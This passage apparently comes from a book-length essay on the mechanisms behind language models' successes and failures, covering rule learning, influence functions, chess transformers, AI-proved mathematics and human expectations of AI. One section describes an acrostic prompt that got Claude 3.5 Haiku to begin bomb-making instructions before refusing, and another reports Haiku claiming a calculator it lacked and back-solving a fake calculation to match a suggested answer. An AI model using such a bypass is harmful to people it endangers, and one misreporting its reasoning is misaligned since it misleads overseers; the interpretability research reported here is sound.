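Some people extend the idea of shallow rules to the whole language model, describing it as a huge lookup table whose entries are small circuits instead of answers. Each circuit does a simple job in one pass, and its output can become another circuit's input. Superposition would let the model hold a great many of these circuits. *Mathematical Models of Computation in Superposition* (2024) gives a construction in which a network of width d imitates circuits of width about d^1.5, ignoring logarithmic factors. By that estimate, a layer of 10,000 units could imitate a layer of about a million. The result shows that such compression is possible in theory, but it doesn't show that trained language models use it.

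Another part of the argument is that a token carries much less information than the model's internal state. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, each token can carry at most about 17 bits, and usually fewer because text is partly predictable. An internal state of 4,096 numbers at 16 bits each takes up about 65,000 bits. If a model could pass on only its latest token, it would lose most of what it had worked out. It would struggle to keep track of a complicated plan or search, and might try one familiar strategy after another instead of learning from the last failure.

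At each new position, the model can use attention to read not just the earlier tokens but also the internal states it computed at those positions. If layer 10 computes a result at one word, layers 11 and above can use it at every later word, even if it never appears in the text. This is a serious objection to treating 17 bits as the model's whole short-term memory.

Still, as in Othello-GPT, a layer can use only the results of earlier layers, so a result from the last layer can get back to the first only as a token. If a calculation has more dependent steps than the model can fit into its layers, the model must write some intermediate results into the text. A carry is a single bit and easily fits into one token, but a chess position has to be spread over many. This makes a long search slow but not impossible, so the argument doesn't establish that models can't plan or search.

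### Handing the calculation to a program

A model can also write a program and have a computer run it, so the model doesn't have to do the calculation itself. A short Python program can decode any shift cipher by changing one number. Writing that program is a common task, even though decoding a shift of 2 is rare. Another short program can apply SHA-1 500 times.

The model still has to write the right program. Wu and colleagues invented a version of Python that counts the items in a list from 1 instead of 0, and models were worse at writing and following programs in it than in ordinary Python. The model can also misread the question. If it enters 44 + 58 + 88 − 5 for the kiwi problem, a calculator will return 185, which is the wrong answer.

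### Missing rules, weak rules and accumulated errors

A model can get the same low score whether it has no suitable rule, the right rule has too little influence on the answer, or small errors accumulate over many steps.

Wrong answers sometimes help to distinguish a missing rule from a weak one. Given a sentence encoded with a shift of 12, GPT-4 answered "Wait, we are not prepared for the apocalypse yet." The correct answer was "Well, it was not exactly planned from the beginning." Occasional slips would have left most letters right, so this looks more like a missing rule. In a rot-13 message, GPT-4 decoded most of the words correctly but replaced the unusual name "Annathon" with "Annabeth". It had evidently learned the rule for rot-13, but too weakly to overcome the more familiar name.

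Researchers can test whether a model has learned a rule weakly by strengthening that rule. The taxi model made fewer illegal moves when Beckmann and colleagues boosted its position signal. If a model hadn't learned the rule at all, there would be nothing to boost, though it might still reach the answer by writing out the steps or using a program.

A model is more likely to make an error somewhere in a longer task. If every step has a 99 per cent chance of being right and the model never corrects a mistake, it will complete ten steps correctly 90 per cent of the time and a hundred steps 37 per cent of the time. Success would also decline with length if projects occasionally contained a step the model could not do, as in the earlier example based on Cunningham's theory. To tell the two causes apart, researchers can run the same task repeatedly. Random errors will occur in different places,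 while a missing rule will stop the model at the same step each time. Supplying the correct result of that step should let the model continue.

Accuracy can fall faster as questions get longer than a constant error rate would produce. If a model had a 90 per cent chance of getting each step right, its accuracy would go from 90 to 81 to 73 per cent, so each extra step would lower accuracy slightly less than the one before. Mirzadeh and colleagues lengthened their maths questions one clause at a time and found that accuracy fell faster as they added more. Either the extra clauses were harder, or the models handled each step less reliably in a longer question.

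Štefánik and colleagues want to find out whether a model's internal state can reveal a fragile answer before anyone alters the question. Competitors predict whether a model that solves a problem will still solve it after a given kind of change. In early trials on a model with 8 billion parameters, a probe of the internal state was right 58 per cent of the time and a method based on the model's confidence 69 per cent, against 50 per cent for guessing. The probe's margin of error was about 7.5 percentage points, so it may not have been better than chance.

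## How stored rules produce answers that no training example contains

Language models do worst on tasks that are rare in their training data, yet much of what they write appears nowhere in that data. People call such output "new", which can mean four different things.

A model may apply a learned rule to an input that was not in its training data. For example, if it has learned rot-13, it can decode a message that someone wrote this morning.

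A model may combine familiar pieces in a new way. For example, image generators sometimes draw shirts with three sleeves, though their training pictures contain many sleeves and are unlikely to include such a shirt.

A language model's answer may seem new only because the observer didn't know of the published result it retrieved. In October 2025, Kevin Weil of OpenAI announced that GPT-5 had solved ten open problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős. According to The Decoder's *Leading OpenAI researcher announced a GPT-5 math breakthrough that never happened*, Thomas Bloom, who runs the website that lists these problems, replied that "open" there meant only that he didn't know of a solution. GPT-5 had found published papers that Bloom had missed.

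A model may also find a new method. In May 2026, an OpenAI model disproved Erdős's unit-distance conjecture, which concerns how many pairs of points in a plane can lie exactly one unit apart. The solution used a branch of mathematics that nobody had successfully applied to the problem before, according to Quanta Magazine, and related techniques solved other important problems within days. But that branch already existed, so the solution was also a new combination of familiar things.

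### Calculations made of familiar pieces

In *Faith and Fate*, Dziri, Lu and colleagues (2023) tested whether language models solve new problems by matching pieces of calculations they have seen. They drew each calculation as a graph, with a node for every intermediate value and arrows showing which values each one depends on. To find 7 × 49, for example, we multiply 7 by 9 to get 63, write 3 and carry 6. Then we multiply 7 by 4 to get 28 and add the 6 to get 34, so the answer is 343. The steps that produce the 3 and the carried 6 are the same in 7 × 59 and 7 × 89, so a model can see these steps many times without seeing 7 × 49.

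The researchers counted how often such pieces appeared in the training data. Pieces of the problems a model got right had appeared much more often than pieces of the problems it got wrong. The researchers took this as a sign of pattern matching. The correlation fits that explanation, but a model that was gradually learning the algorithm could show the same correlation, because it would get more practice at common steps.

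A second experiment is harder to explain if the model learned an algorithm. Dziri and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-3 on about 1.8 million multiplications. The model was almost perfect on new problems of the sizes it had trained on, but it failed on larger ones, even when its training examples showed every step of the calculation. Training it for much longer didn't produce grokking.

The written steps often didn't determine the answer either. When the model multiplied a four-digit number by a two-digit number, 82.3 per cent of its correct answers followed at least one mistake in the steps. Dziri and colleagues suggest that the model had memorised many products from its original training text. There are 810,000 such products, so it probably hadn't memorised most of them. Heuristics could also have produced answers without the steps. The researchers found that models learned to get a product's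 last digit from the last digits of the two numbers, and its first digit from their first digits.

They also argue that long calculations are almost bound to fail. Suppose a correct calculation goes wrong at each step with probability ε, and a wrong one gets back on track with probability c. After many steps,

share of calculations that are correct ≈ c / (c + ε)

If ε is 1 per cent and c is 0.1 per cent, only 9 per cent of the calculations end up correct. Dziri and colleagues assume that c is small because a wrong intermediate value rarely leads to the right result by luck. A model that can check its work and try again has a much higher c. If c were 50 per cent, 98 per cent of the calculations would be correct. The argument therefore applies to the models of 2023, which wrote one answer from start to finish, but much less to a system that tests a proof with a computer and repairs it.

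### Which documents an answer depends on

Dziri and colleagues compared calculations with the training examples they resembled. Ruis, Mozes and colleagues (2024), in *Procedural Knowledge in Pretraining Drives Reasoning in Large Language Models*, tried to measure which documents actually affected an answer. The exact method would be to remove a document, train the model again and see how the answer's probability changed. That is far too expensive, so they estimated the change with influence functions:

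influence ≈ −(gradient of the answer's log-probability) · H⁻¹ · (gradient of the document's loss)

A gradient lists how a quantity changes as each parameter changes, and H describes the curvature of the training loss. A document has high influence on an answer if adjusting the parameters to predict the document better also makes the answer more probable.

The researchers ranked 5 million documents for two models from the company Cohere, with 7 and 35 billion parameters. Each model answered 40 factual questions, such as the height of the tallest mountain, and 40 questions that needed a calculation, such as (7 − 4) × 7 or the slope of a line between two points.

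For factual questions, the answer appeared in the 500 most influential documents 55 per cent of the time with the smaller model and 30 per cent with the larger one. The answers to calculations almost never appeared there, even when they were elsewhere in the 5 million documents. Documents that influenced the answer to one slope question tended to influence the answers to other slope questions with different numbers. For most slope questions, the top 100 documents included several that showed how to calculate a slope, in mathematical notation or code. Each document also had less influence on answers to calculations than on answers to factual questions.

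This is good evidence that the models don't retrieve stored solutions to these problems. They could still have learned either an algorithm or a set of heuristics from the documents, since worked examples could strengthen either one. The method is also approximate, because it considers only the feed-forward layers and a sample of 5 million documents. That sample is a small part of the training data, so it may not include the most important document for an answer. Ruis and colleagues also chose calculations that the models usually got right and traced procedures only within one type of task, so their results concern known rules applied to new numbers, not new combinations of rules.

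### A theory that predicts new pictures

Researchers can derive how new combinations arise in one kind of image generator. Kamb and Ganguli (2024), in *An analytic theory of creativity in convolutional diffusion models*, studied networks that turn random noise into a picture by removing a little noise at a time.

They first worked out what a perfect network would do. At each step, it would estimate how likely the noisy image was to have come from each training picture, and move the image towards the likely ones. As the image got closer to one picture, the network would rate that picture as more likely and move the image towards it more strongly. The process would end with an exact copy of a training picture, so a network that fully met its training objective could never produce anything new.

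Convolutional networks can't do this because they mostly decide how to change each pixel by looking at a small window around it, and they apply the same rule everywhere in the image. Kamb and Ganguli derived the best possible rule under these two limits. This rule pulls each pixel towards small patches of the training pictures instead of whole pictures, so distant parts of the image can follow different pictures. The result is a mosaic in which every pixel matches the centre of the training patch that its surroundings most resemble.

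In the simplest example, the training set has one all-black picture and one all-white picture, and the windows are 3 by 3 pixels. The network can then produce any pattern in which every pixel has the majority colour of its window. An image with a black half and a white half qualifies, because a pixel at the border has the same colour as six of the nine pixels in its window, counting itself. A black 4-by-4 square on a white background doesn't qualify, because a corner pixel has only four black pixels in its window. Turning the square's four corner pixels white makes the image qualify. The number of possible patterns grows exponentially with the size of the image, even though neither training picture contains an edge.

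To test the theory, Kamb and Ganguli gave it the same random noise as trained networks and compared the finished pictures. Across two types of network and four collections of small images, the median r² was between 0.89 and 0.96, where 1 is a perfect match. They had to measure the window size from the trained networks, but the rest of each prediction came from the theory and the training pictures. The theory also reproduced trousers with three legs. Late in the process, the windows are less than about five pixels wide, so one part of the picture can become a leg without any information about how many legs the picture already has.

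The theory does not transfer directly to language models, which use attention to combine information from distant parts of a text. Even for images, its predictions were less accurate when the network had attention layers. Its median r² on such a network was 0.77, compared with 0.48 for the theory that the network copies training pictures. The network often turned what would have been a jumbled mosaic into a recognisable object. Text also has no close equivalent of moving a patch, because moving a phrase to another sentence can change its meaning.

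The general idea may still apply to language models. When a network can't reach the perfect solution to its training task, its limits help determine what it does instead. For a language model, those limits might include its storage capacity and the order in which it learns its rules. But this is only an analogy, and unlike the image theory, it can't be used to predict what a particular model will produce.

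### Chess without search

Chess programs traditionally choose moves by searching through possible continuations. *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers* (Ruoss et al., 2024) examines how well a transformer can play without searching. Memorising positions wouldn't be enough, because chess has far too many of them.

The researchers collected 10 million games and used Stockfish 16, a leading chess program that uses search, to score the legal moves in each position, producing about 15 billion scores. They then trained transformers with up to 270 million parameters to predict the scores. To play, the network estimates a score for each legal move and picks the best. The largest network reached a grandmaster-level rating of 2895 against people in fast games on the website Lichess.

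The network's skill comes from search that Stockfish did beforehand, but it can apply that skill to positions Stockfish never scored. It doesn't fully match Stockfish. Its input is also only the current position, so it can't detect when a move would repeat an earlier position and allow a draw.

The transformer's rating doesn't show whether it relies on heuristics or has learned to look ahead within a single pass. Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024), in *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, investigated this in a different transformer, which proposes moves for Leela Chess Zero. Activation patching showed that the network's activations at the squares involved in future moves had an unusually large effect on its choice. Some attention heads moved information between the squares of earlier and later moves. A probe could predict the best move two turns ahead with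 92 per cent accuracy.

Jenner and colleagues chose puzzles that had one best line of play and were hard to solve with simple heuristics. Their results show that Leela's network can look ahead, but not how often it does. Cruz (2025), in *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, found that the network can process information about positions up to seven moves ahead and consider several lines of play, but that its look-ahead depends heavily on the position. *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* (2025) argues that the network's learned preferences can override its look-ahead, so it can find a good continuation and still play a different move.

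Another chess transformer, CF-240M, shows how sensitive such networks can be to details. In one position described in *Mastering Chess with a Transformer Model* (2024), it pushes a pawn to trap White's rook. With a single white pawn removed, it no longer makes that move. A crude rule for trapping rooks wouldn't distinguish the two positions, though a more detailed heuristic or a short look-ahead could.

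### Open problems as a test

If nobody has solved a mathematical problem, a model can't have memorised the solution. *FrontierMath Erdős* (Adamczewski and Bloom, 2026) therefore tested models on 68 conjectures that were open in August 2026. Bloom, whose correction had ended the GPT-5 episode, picked the ones he thought most interesting and difficult. A model had to prove or disprove each conjecture in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step of a proof. The model had no internet access but could search 476,000 mathematics papers from 2022 or earlier.

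Five models made one attempt at each conjecture, with a budget of $300. GPT-6 Astra solved two and the others solved none. In further attempts, some with larger budgets, Astra solved three more.

| Problem | Question | Answer | Successful attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | If all the subsets of n whole numbers have different sums, must the largest number be at least a fixed fraction of 2ⁿ? | No | 2 of 4 |
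| 74 | Can a network need infinitely many colours if removing very few links makes any finite part two-colourable? | No | 6 of 6 |
| 126 | If we add every pair from a set of n numbers, do the sums have many more than log n prime factors between them? | Yes | 4 of 4 |
| 548 | Does a network with enough links contain every branching pattern of a given size? | Yes | 1 of 3 |
| 571 | Can the most links that a network of n points can have without containing some two-colourable pattern grow like n^α, for every fraction α from 1 up to 2? | Yes | 1 of 3 |

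Problem 1 dates from 1931. Every subset of 1, 2, 4 and 8 has a different sum. The same is true of 3, 5, 6 and 7, which are all below 8. Mathematicians had found sets of n numbers whose largest number was about 0.22 × 2ⁿ. Astra proved that 0.22 can be replaced by any smaller positive fraction if n is large enough.

Problem 548, the Erdős–Sós conjecture, had been open since 1962. The conjecture is that a network of n points with more than (k − 2)n/2 links contains every tree with k points, where a tree is a connected network without loops. For k = 3, this means that if there are more than n/2 links, two of them must share a point. Astra's proof counts the links from the first point to later ones, added up over every ordering of the n points. With m links, the total is 2m(n − 1)!. By induction, the total is at most (k − 2)n! if some tree with k points is missing. A network missing such a tree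 therefore has m ≤ (k − 2)n/2, which proves the conjecture.

Induction and counting the same thing in two ways are both standard techniques, but mathematicians had missed what to count. Bloom calls the proof "surprisingly short and elegant".

These results rule out the explanation that Astra remembered complete solutions, but its success was limited. Adamczewski and Bloom made 172 completed attempts at 56 of the remaining conjectures, and all failed.

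### OpenAI's manuscripts and the checks since

On 6 October 2026, OpenAI published 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, covering 372 groups of results. Leech, Fraser and Grietzer report in *On mass-produced math* (2026) that OpenAI claimed full solutions for 63 per cent of the problems and solutions of special cases for another 27 per cent. Counterexamples made up 21 per cent of the results, so most were general proofs. OpenAI had given the model about 4,000 problems and published results for roughly 9 per cent of them.

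OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts the next day because of a sign error and revised 14 others, according to Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI’s AI solving problems that stumped researchers*. By late November, about 42 per cent of the main results had a Lean proof. Andrew Sutherland of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology expects most of the results to be correct or fixable, but some proofs to contain errors, possibly serious ones, according to Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026). Independent evidence is growing for the Erdős problems. By 29 October, Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) listed 17 of the 68 conjectures as solved, many of them by proofs in OpenAI's release.

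A Lean proof settles whether the conclusion follows, but a mathematician still has to check that the formal statement matches the original problem. The Lean proof may also differ from the written proof. In September, OpenAI announced a solution to a case of the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations of fluid flow. A team led by Anders Hansen at Cambridge found that OpenAI's Lean code did not correspond to the accompanying paper, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* (2026). Hansen thinks the code contains a solution, and OpenAI says its models may have found two different proofs.

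The origin of the ideas is also disputed. Tristan Buckmaster and Levent Alpöge, two mathematicians who had been working on Navier–Stokes, alleged that OpenAI had accessed their data and used their ideas. OpenAI denied this, as Information Age's *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock* (2026) reports. Lean can't settle the dispute, because it checks whether a proof is correct, not where its ideas came from.

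Another announcement, made by OpenAI on 26 October, has held up better. The company said its model had proved that Yang–Mills theory, which physicists use to describe three of the four fundamental forces, is mathematically sound. A committee of five physicists convened by OpenAI compared the Lean statement with the original problem and accepted the result on 10 November. Its members do not claim to fully understand the 1,147-page written proof, which OpenAI had not yet published. According to Mint's *AI has proved that a theory underpinning fundamental physics is trustworthy*, the proof builds on techniques that Tadeusz Balaban developed in the 1980s. The physicist Edward Witten believes that ten people like Balaban would have finished the work by the 1990s.

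### When is a proof more than recombination?

In one sense, every proof is a recombination. Lean builds all of its proofs from a few axioms and fixed rules of inference. How much of a proof is new therefore depends on which pieces we count as already available. The Yang–Mills proof may contain little that is new if we count Balaban's techniques, but a great deal if we count only the axioms.

Combining known techniques can also be extremely hard. With 1,000 techniques, there are 10³⁰ ways to choose a sequence of ten, and most of them fail. A model that finds the right one has done more than store the techniques, even if it invented none of them. Adamczewski and Bloom write that people often solve open problems by combining existing ideas, and that even a famous problem may need only a small change to a known method.

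Further evidence could still place a proof closer to one end of the scale. A thorough search of earlier work might show that nobody had used its central idea before. Other mathematicians might use the idea to solve further problems, as they did after the unit-distance result. Repeated attempts can also help. Astra's four proofs of problem 126 seem to contain three different arguments, which makes it less likely that it was adapting one close precedent. For an open model, researchers could try to trace a proof to documents in the model's training data, as Ruis and colleagues did, but OpenAI hasn't released the model behind its manuscripts.

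*From Solvers to Research* (2026) describes a stricter experiment, the "AlphaZero Test", proposed by the mathematician Peter Sarnak. A theorem prover must settle the Ramanujan conjecture from its elementary statement, without access to outside data or theory. The conjecture, which Srinivasa Ramanujan proposed in 1916, limits the size of the numbers in a certain sequence. Pierre Deligne completed the proof in 1974 using tools from algebraic geometry. A system that succeeded would have to develop some substitute for those tools, which would be strong evidence of a new method. Failure would be less informative, since mathematicians needed 58 years and could build on one another's theories.

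Researchers could also train a model only on earlier mathematics and measure how many bits it needs to encode a new proof. A routine variation should need few bits, and an unfamiliar idea should need more. The result would depend on the model and on how the proof was written, and a long, tedious calculation might need more bits than a short insight. But the measurement would at least replace a yes-or-no question with an answerable one about how far the proof is from a specified body of mathematics.

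## When a model's method surprises people

We can measure in bits how much a model's behaviour surprises a person, just as we can measure how unexpected a proof is for a model. If the person gave the outcome a probability of p, the surprise is −log₂ p bits. Suppose a model gets an easy sum wrong. The error carries 4.3 bits of surprise for a user who was 95 per cent sure the model would succeed, but only 1 bit for a user who was 50 per cent sure, although the model did the same thing in both cases. The first user's surprise at such errors will shrink with experience, even if the model never changes.

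### Unfamiliar methods and unfamiliar answers

People have expectations about a model's methods as well as its answers. Claude 3.5 Haiku gives the expected answer to 36 + 59, but it does so by combining the sum's approximate size with its exact last digit. Llama 3.1 8B correctly answers that six months after August is February, but it first adds 8 and 6 to get 14. The shirts with three sleeves are the opposite case. The picture is strange, but the image generator made it with the same local rules that produce its ordinary shirts.

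An unfamiliar method is harder to notice when it produces a familiar answer. A third sleeve is easy to see, but a correct answer of 95 gives people no reason to ask how the model got it. Researchers needed attribution graphs to find the two pathways. People can also miss an unfamiliar answer if it reads like a familiar one. *Plausibility as Failure* (2025), a study of how people judge language models' errors, found that fluent wording and citations can hide factual mistakes.

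A model's hidden method matters when someone uses one success to predict the next. A user who assumes that the model carries digits will expect it to be about as reliable on 4,785 + 3,217 as on any other four-digit sum. If the model estimates its carries instead, it is unusually likely to get this sum wrong, because the last three digits add up to 1,002, barely enough to carry into the thousands.

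### What one right answer leads people to expect

Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?*, measured how people make these predictions. They asked online participants how likely an unnamed language model was to answer a question correctly, then showed participants how the model had answered a different question and let them revise their estimate. The questions came from 79 tasks in two standard benchmarks, and the final dataset had 18,972 examples.

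For most random pairs of questions, people kept their first estimate. The researchers therefore trained BERT, a small language model, to find pairs that would change people's estimates, and showed those more often. Given one pair that changed an estimate and one that didn't, BERT ranked them correctly 81 per cent of the time, compared with 60 per cent for a rule that used only whether the first answer was right. People's expectations therefore follow patterns, and BERT predicted that a wrong answer was more likely to change them than a right one.

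The patterns would be sensible for judging a person. People who saw a correct answer to an economics question about saving became more confident that the model could work out a short arithmetic expression. Llama 2 70B got the economics question right but the arithmetic wrong. It also correctly answered a question about what the philosopher David Hume thought morality was based on, but failed one that asked whether stabbing someone or taking away a child's games was clearly wrong.

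Such errors matter because people choose which questions to give a model. Vafa and colleagues define its performance in use as

performance in use = Σ (share of the questions people give it) × (1 if it answers correctly, 0 if not)

where the sum runs over all questions. In their example, two models answer every arithmetic question correctly. The second can also do multivariable calculus, but not the simpler single-variable kind. A user who trusts the first model only with arithmetic gets nothing but right answers. If the same user trusts the second with all mathematics, and the three kinds of question are equally common, a third of the answers will be wrong. The second model is at least as good on every question and still does worse in use. The researchers prove that some pattern of human choices can always reverse the ranking in this way, unless one of the models gets everything right or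 everything wrong. The proof doesn't say how often real people choose like that.

To estimate the effect, they compared BERT's predictions of what people would believe with the answers of eight language models. A model scored higher when people were predicted to be confident about the questions it got right and doubtful about those it got wrong. They varied how much doubt about wrong answers counted, to represent users who need to be 50, 90, 95 or 99 per cent sure before they rely on a model.

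| Model | 50% sure | 90% sure | 95% sure | 99% sure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 0.569 | 0.408 | 0.386 | 0.379 |
| Llama 2 70B | 0.512 | 0.393 | 0.384 | 0.381 |
| Alpaca 7B | 0.466 | 0.397 | 0.393 | 0.392 |

Of the eight models, GPT-4 had the best score in the first column and the worst in the last. Vafa and colleagues conclude that larger models can create false confidence. This is plausible, since a more capable model gives people more successes to generalise from, and its remaining failures may be on very similar tasks.

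The reversal is small, though. In the last column, the score is almost entirely one minus people's average confidence on questions the model gets wrong. That confidence was roughly 61 per cent for Alpaca and 62 or 63 per cent for GPT-4, based on 500 sampled pairs of questions. The study covers only models available by early 2024 and judgements based on a single answer, and its participants never decided whether to use a model for anything. It is good evidence that a more capable model isn't automatically easier to predict, but weaker evidence that it is harder to predict.

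### Projecting human difficulty

Dreyfuss and Raux (2024), in *Human Learning about AI*, tested whether people make these mistakes because they assume that questions they find hard are also hard for the model. They gave 414 multiple-choice maths questions from international school tests to adults and to ChatGPT, which then ran on GPT-3.5. The adults got 67 per cent right on average and ChatGPT got 82 per cent. But ChatGPT got about a fifth of the questions wrong at every level of human difficulty, including those that nearly everyone could do.

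Other participants predicted how either ChatGPT or a randomly chosen person would do. They expected both to do worse on harder questions, but they expected ChatGPT's performance to drop only about half as steeply. They lowered their expectations of ChatGPT more after seeing it fail an easy question than after seeing it fail a hard one. This is a reasonable way to judge people, because someone who can't answer easy questions probably can't answer hard ones. But the difficulty of a question ChatGPT had failed was almost no help in predicting how it would do on others.

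A second experiment let participants learn from experience. They chose 60 times whether to give a question to a person or to an AI, and saw after each choice whether it had succeeded. People got 78 per cent of the easy questions and 23 per cent of the hard ones right, while the AI got 66 per cent of both. The best policy was to use people for the easy questions and the AI for the hard ones, which averaged 72 per cent, compared with 66 per cent for using the AI for everything.

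In an experiment by Dreyfuss and Raux, 34 per cent of participants ended up using the AI for everything when it had a name and appeared to type its answers, but only 15 per cent did when the researchers described it as a "black box". Each group had fewer than 60 people, and the researchers had picked the AI's success rates to tempt people into overusing it, so the percentages won't carry over to ordinary use. The difference between the groups is still informative because those rates were the same in both.

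The same habit can make people give up on a good system. In a field experiment with Dewey, a chatbot that answers parents' questions, parents saw real answers that missed the point. Some were mistakes a person might make, like answering a question about which car seat to buy with advice on where to install it. Others were stranger, as if the chatbot had answered the same question by recommending baby food. Parents had rated both kinds equally useless, but 49 per cent of those who saw the reasonable errors then chose a link to the chatbot over a link to articles, compared with 39 per cent of those who saw the strange ones. Most of Dewey's answers are very useful, so the strange errors put people off more than they should have.

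*Capturing Humans' Mental Models of AI* (2023) found that people expected an AI's different abilities to be highly correlated, even after seeing evidence that they weren't. *Beliefs and Misconceptions around Integrated Conversational AI* (2026) describes people's tendency to decide that a model either can or can't do something, with nothing in between. *A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence* (2026) presents an economic model in which a system's average quality matters less if users can't work out where it is reliable.

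An examiner can use a few questions to check whether a student understands metaphor because students misunderstand it in familiar ways. *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models* (Mancoridis et al., 2025) argues that a test designed for people is valid for a language model only if the model misunderstands the concept as people do. In the paper's experiments, models often passed the key questions and then failed when asked to use the concept.

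### Rules that run side by side

People often expect a model to work through a task one step at a time. In *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models*, a philosophical review of research on model internals, Beckmann and Queloz (2025) say that models differ from human thinkers mainly in using many dissimilar mechanisms in parallel.

Anthropic's researchers gave Haiku a phrase whose first letters spelled "bomb" and told it to put the letters together and explain how to make one. Haiku refuses when asked directly how to make a bomb, but here it wrote the word, started to answer, and objected only in the next sentence.

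A person who had just spelled out "bomb" would know what the word was. According to the attribution graph, separate pathways in Haiku extracted the letters, and each promoted its own part of the output. The model never combined the letters into an internal representation of the word, so nothing yet triggered a refusal. Even after writing the word, Haiku did not immediately connect it with the request to make a bomb. When the researchers strongly activated a feature for making a bomb at that point, Haiku could refuse at once. The graph doesn't explain why the connection failed, though the researchers suspect the attention heads.

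### A pattern from another domain

In 2024, many language models answered that 9.11 is larger than 9.8. The research lab Transluce looked for the cause in Llama 3.1 8B with a tool that groups a model's active neurons by what they usually respond to. Some groups responded to the September 11 attacks and others to Bible verses. When the researchers suppressed these neurons, the model gave the right answer.

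Both associations put 9.11 after 9.8, since 9/11 comes after 9/8 on an American calendar and verse 9:11 comes after 9:8 in a book of the Bible. Software versions work the same way. The model may therefore have answered a question about decimals with a rule that is correct for dates and verses. To separate the effect of the ordering from that of the famous date, one could replace 9.11 with 9.13, which also comes after 9.8 in these orderings but isn't a famous date.

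A user's comment under *Introducing Transluce*, the founders' announcement of the lab, describes a similar case. Llama answered that "berry" contains no r's. The user found that neurons for currency and Indian cities were active, presumably because "Rs" is an abbreviation for rupees. After the user suppressed these neurons, Llama counted two r's. This is one person's unverified report about one prompt, and if the two answers were almost equally likely, suppressing almost any group of neurons might have changed the result.

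Intrusions like these surprise people because models and people differ in which inputs they treat as alike. A reader who has just seen the word "bigger" takes 9.11 to be a number. *Large Language Models Do Not Simulate Human Psychology* (2025) argues that models generalise to similar strings of tokens and that we shouldn't expect them to generalise to similar meanings. Its results suggest that overlap in tokens predicts a model's answers better than people's sense of what a text means does.

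Language models evidently respond to similarity in meaning as well as similarity in wording. Anthropic's researchers asked Haiku for the opposite of a word in English, French and Chinese and found that the same features were central to producing the answer in all three, although the prompts had no tokens in common. An observer can't easily tell in advance which kind of similarity will have more influence on a model's answer.

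Llama 3.1 8B is a small model from 2024, so its error is weak evidence of how current models compare decimals. A model that reasons in writing can rewrite 9.8 as 9.80 before comparing the numbers, which makes it look much less like a date or a verse.

### A description of a method the model did not use

After Haiku answered 95, Anthropic's researchers asked how it had reached that answer. It replied that it had added 6 and 9 to get 15, carried the 1, and added the tens. The graph for that conversation contained the same features as the graph for the sum alone, and no sign of carrying.

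The researchers explain the mismatch by how the model learned each skill. It learned to add because adding improved its predictions, and it could use any internal method that worked. It learned to explain addition from texts written by people, who describe carrying. Next-token prediction doesn't require the model's explanation to match its method. Haiku's reply therefore gives a valid way to add 36 and 59, but not the one Haiku used.

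In another test, the researchers gave Haiku a problem that required multiplying the cosine of 23,423 by 5. Haiku can't compute that cosine directly, and it claimed to have used a calculator, which it didn't have. When the prompt included an answer of 4 that someone had supposedly worked out by hand, Haiku wrote 0.8 for the cosine. The graph showed that it had divided 4 by 5 to find a value that would fit. When the researchers changed the suggested answer, Haiku's written "calculation" changed with it.

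But Haiku's account of its steps is sometimes true. On an easier version of the problem, which required the square root of 0.64, the graph showed that the model did use the square root of 64, and it reached the right result whatever answer the prompt suggested. A model's written explanation of its method may well be accurate, then, but confirming it requires a test of this kind.

### People misreport their methods too

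Haiku's reply may not be a special defect, since people also struggle to explain their own thinking. Anthropic points out that even neuroscientists don't know all the details of how their own brains work. In 1977, the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson collected evidence that people are often wrong about the causes of their own choices. In one of their studies, shoppers picked the best of four identical pairs of stockings and strongly favoured the pair on the far right. They said they had chosen on quality, and when the researchers suggested that position might have mattered, nearly all of them denied it.

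Nisbett and Wilson argued that in such cases people come up with a plausible cause from what they know about why people choose stockings, rather than observing the actual cause. Anthropic explained Haiku's reply similarly, as an account drawn from general knowledge of how such things usually happen.

People also mix methods. In the 1980s, the psychologist Robert Siegler studied how young children add small numbers. By looking at each problem separately, he found that they counted up from the larger number on only about a third of the problems, though their average times had suggested they always did. On the others they remembered the answer, counted everything from one, or broke the sum into easier parts, and the same child would use several of these methods. So a model that retrieves a last digit and estimates a size is less strange than it first seems.

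In later work with Elsbeth Stern, Siegler gave children problems such as 18 + 5 − 5. Most of them found a shortcut before they could describe it. They began to answer too quickly to have done the calculation, but still reported that they had added and then subtracted.

A person who uses a mixture of methods, or describes the wrong one, may still be able to add, and the same is true of a model. But the comparison doesn't show that models and people add in the same way. Children mostly choose one method for each problem, whereas Haiku's pathways run at the same time on every sum. Siegler could also learn a lot by asking children how they added, because a child who has just counted on her fingers can usually remember doing so. When Haiku answers in one word, there are no written steps to consult.

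The two kinds of error also have different consequences. We have long experience with people who can't explain how they do something, and we know roughly what else to expect of them. For example, a cook who can't say how much salt she uses can usually still season a soup well. We have no such experience with a system that adds correctly but describes carrying digits when it used another method.

### What a surprise is evidence of

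A surprise is evidence that the observer's expectations were wrong, though a single surprise may be due to chance. If a user expects a model to answer 95 per cent of a certain kind of question correctly, and is right, the model will still fail about one time in twenty. If it fails one time in three, the user needs to revise that expectation.

A model's surprising failures can mislead people about its ability, and its surprising successes can mislead them just as much. The chess transformer with a grandmaster-level rating can accidentally draw by repetition because its input leaves out earlier positions, so such a draw doesn't mean that it plays badly. GPT-5's solutions to ten Erdős problems misled people until the solutions turned out to come from published papers.

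Psychologists distinguish competence, the underlying ability, from performance, what someone does on a particular occasion. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) applies this distinction to language models and notes that a single success or failure doesn't settle whether a model has an ability. A model may fail a test because of the prompt's format or the way a number was split into tokens, just as a child may fail one because she misunderstood the wording. The examiner's surprise at a failure doesn't help identify its cause.

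## What the mechanisms show about competence and understanding

People who disagree about whether language models understand what they write often rely on one of two short arguments. The argument from success goes like this:

1. The model answers questions about addition correctly.
2. Anything that answers questions about a subject correctly understands that subject.
3. So the model understands addition.

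The argument from heuristics reaches the opposite conclusion:

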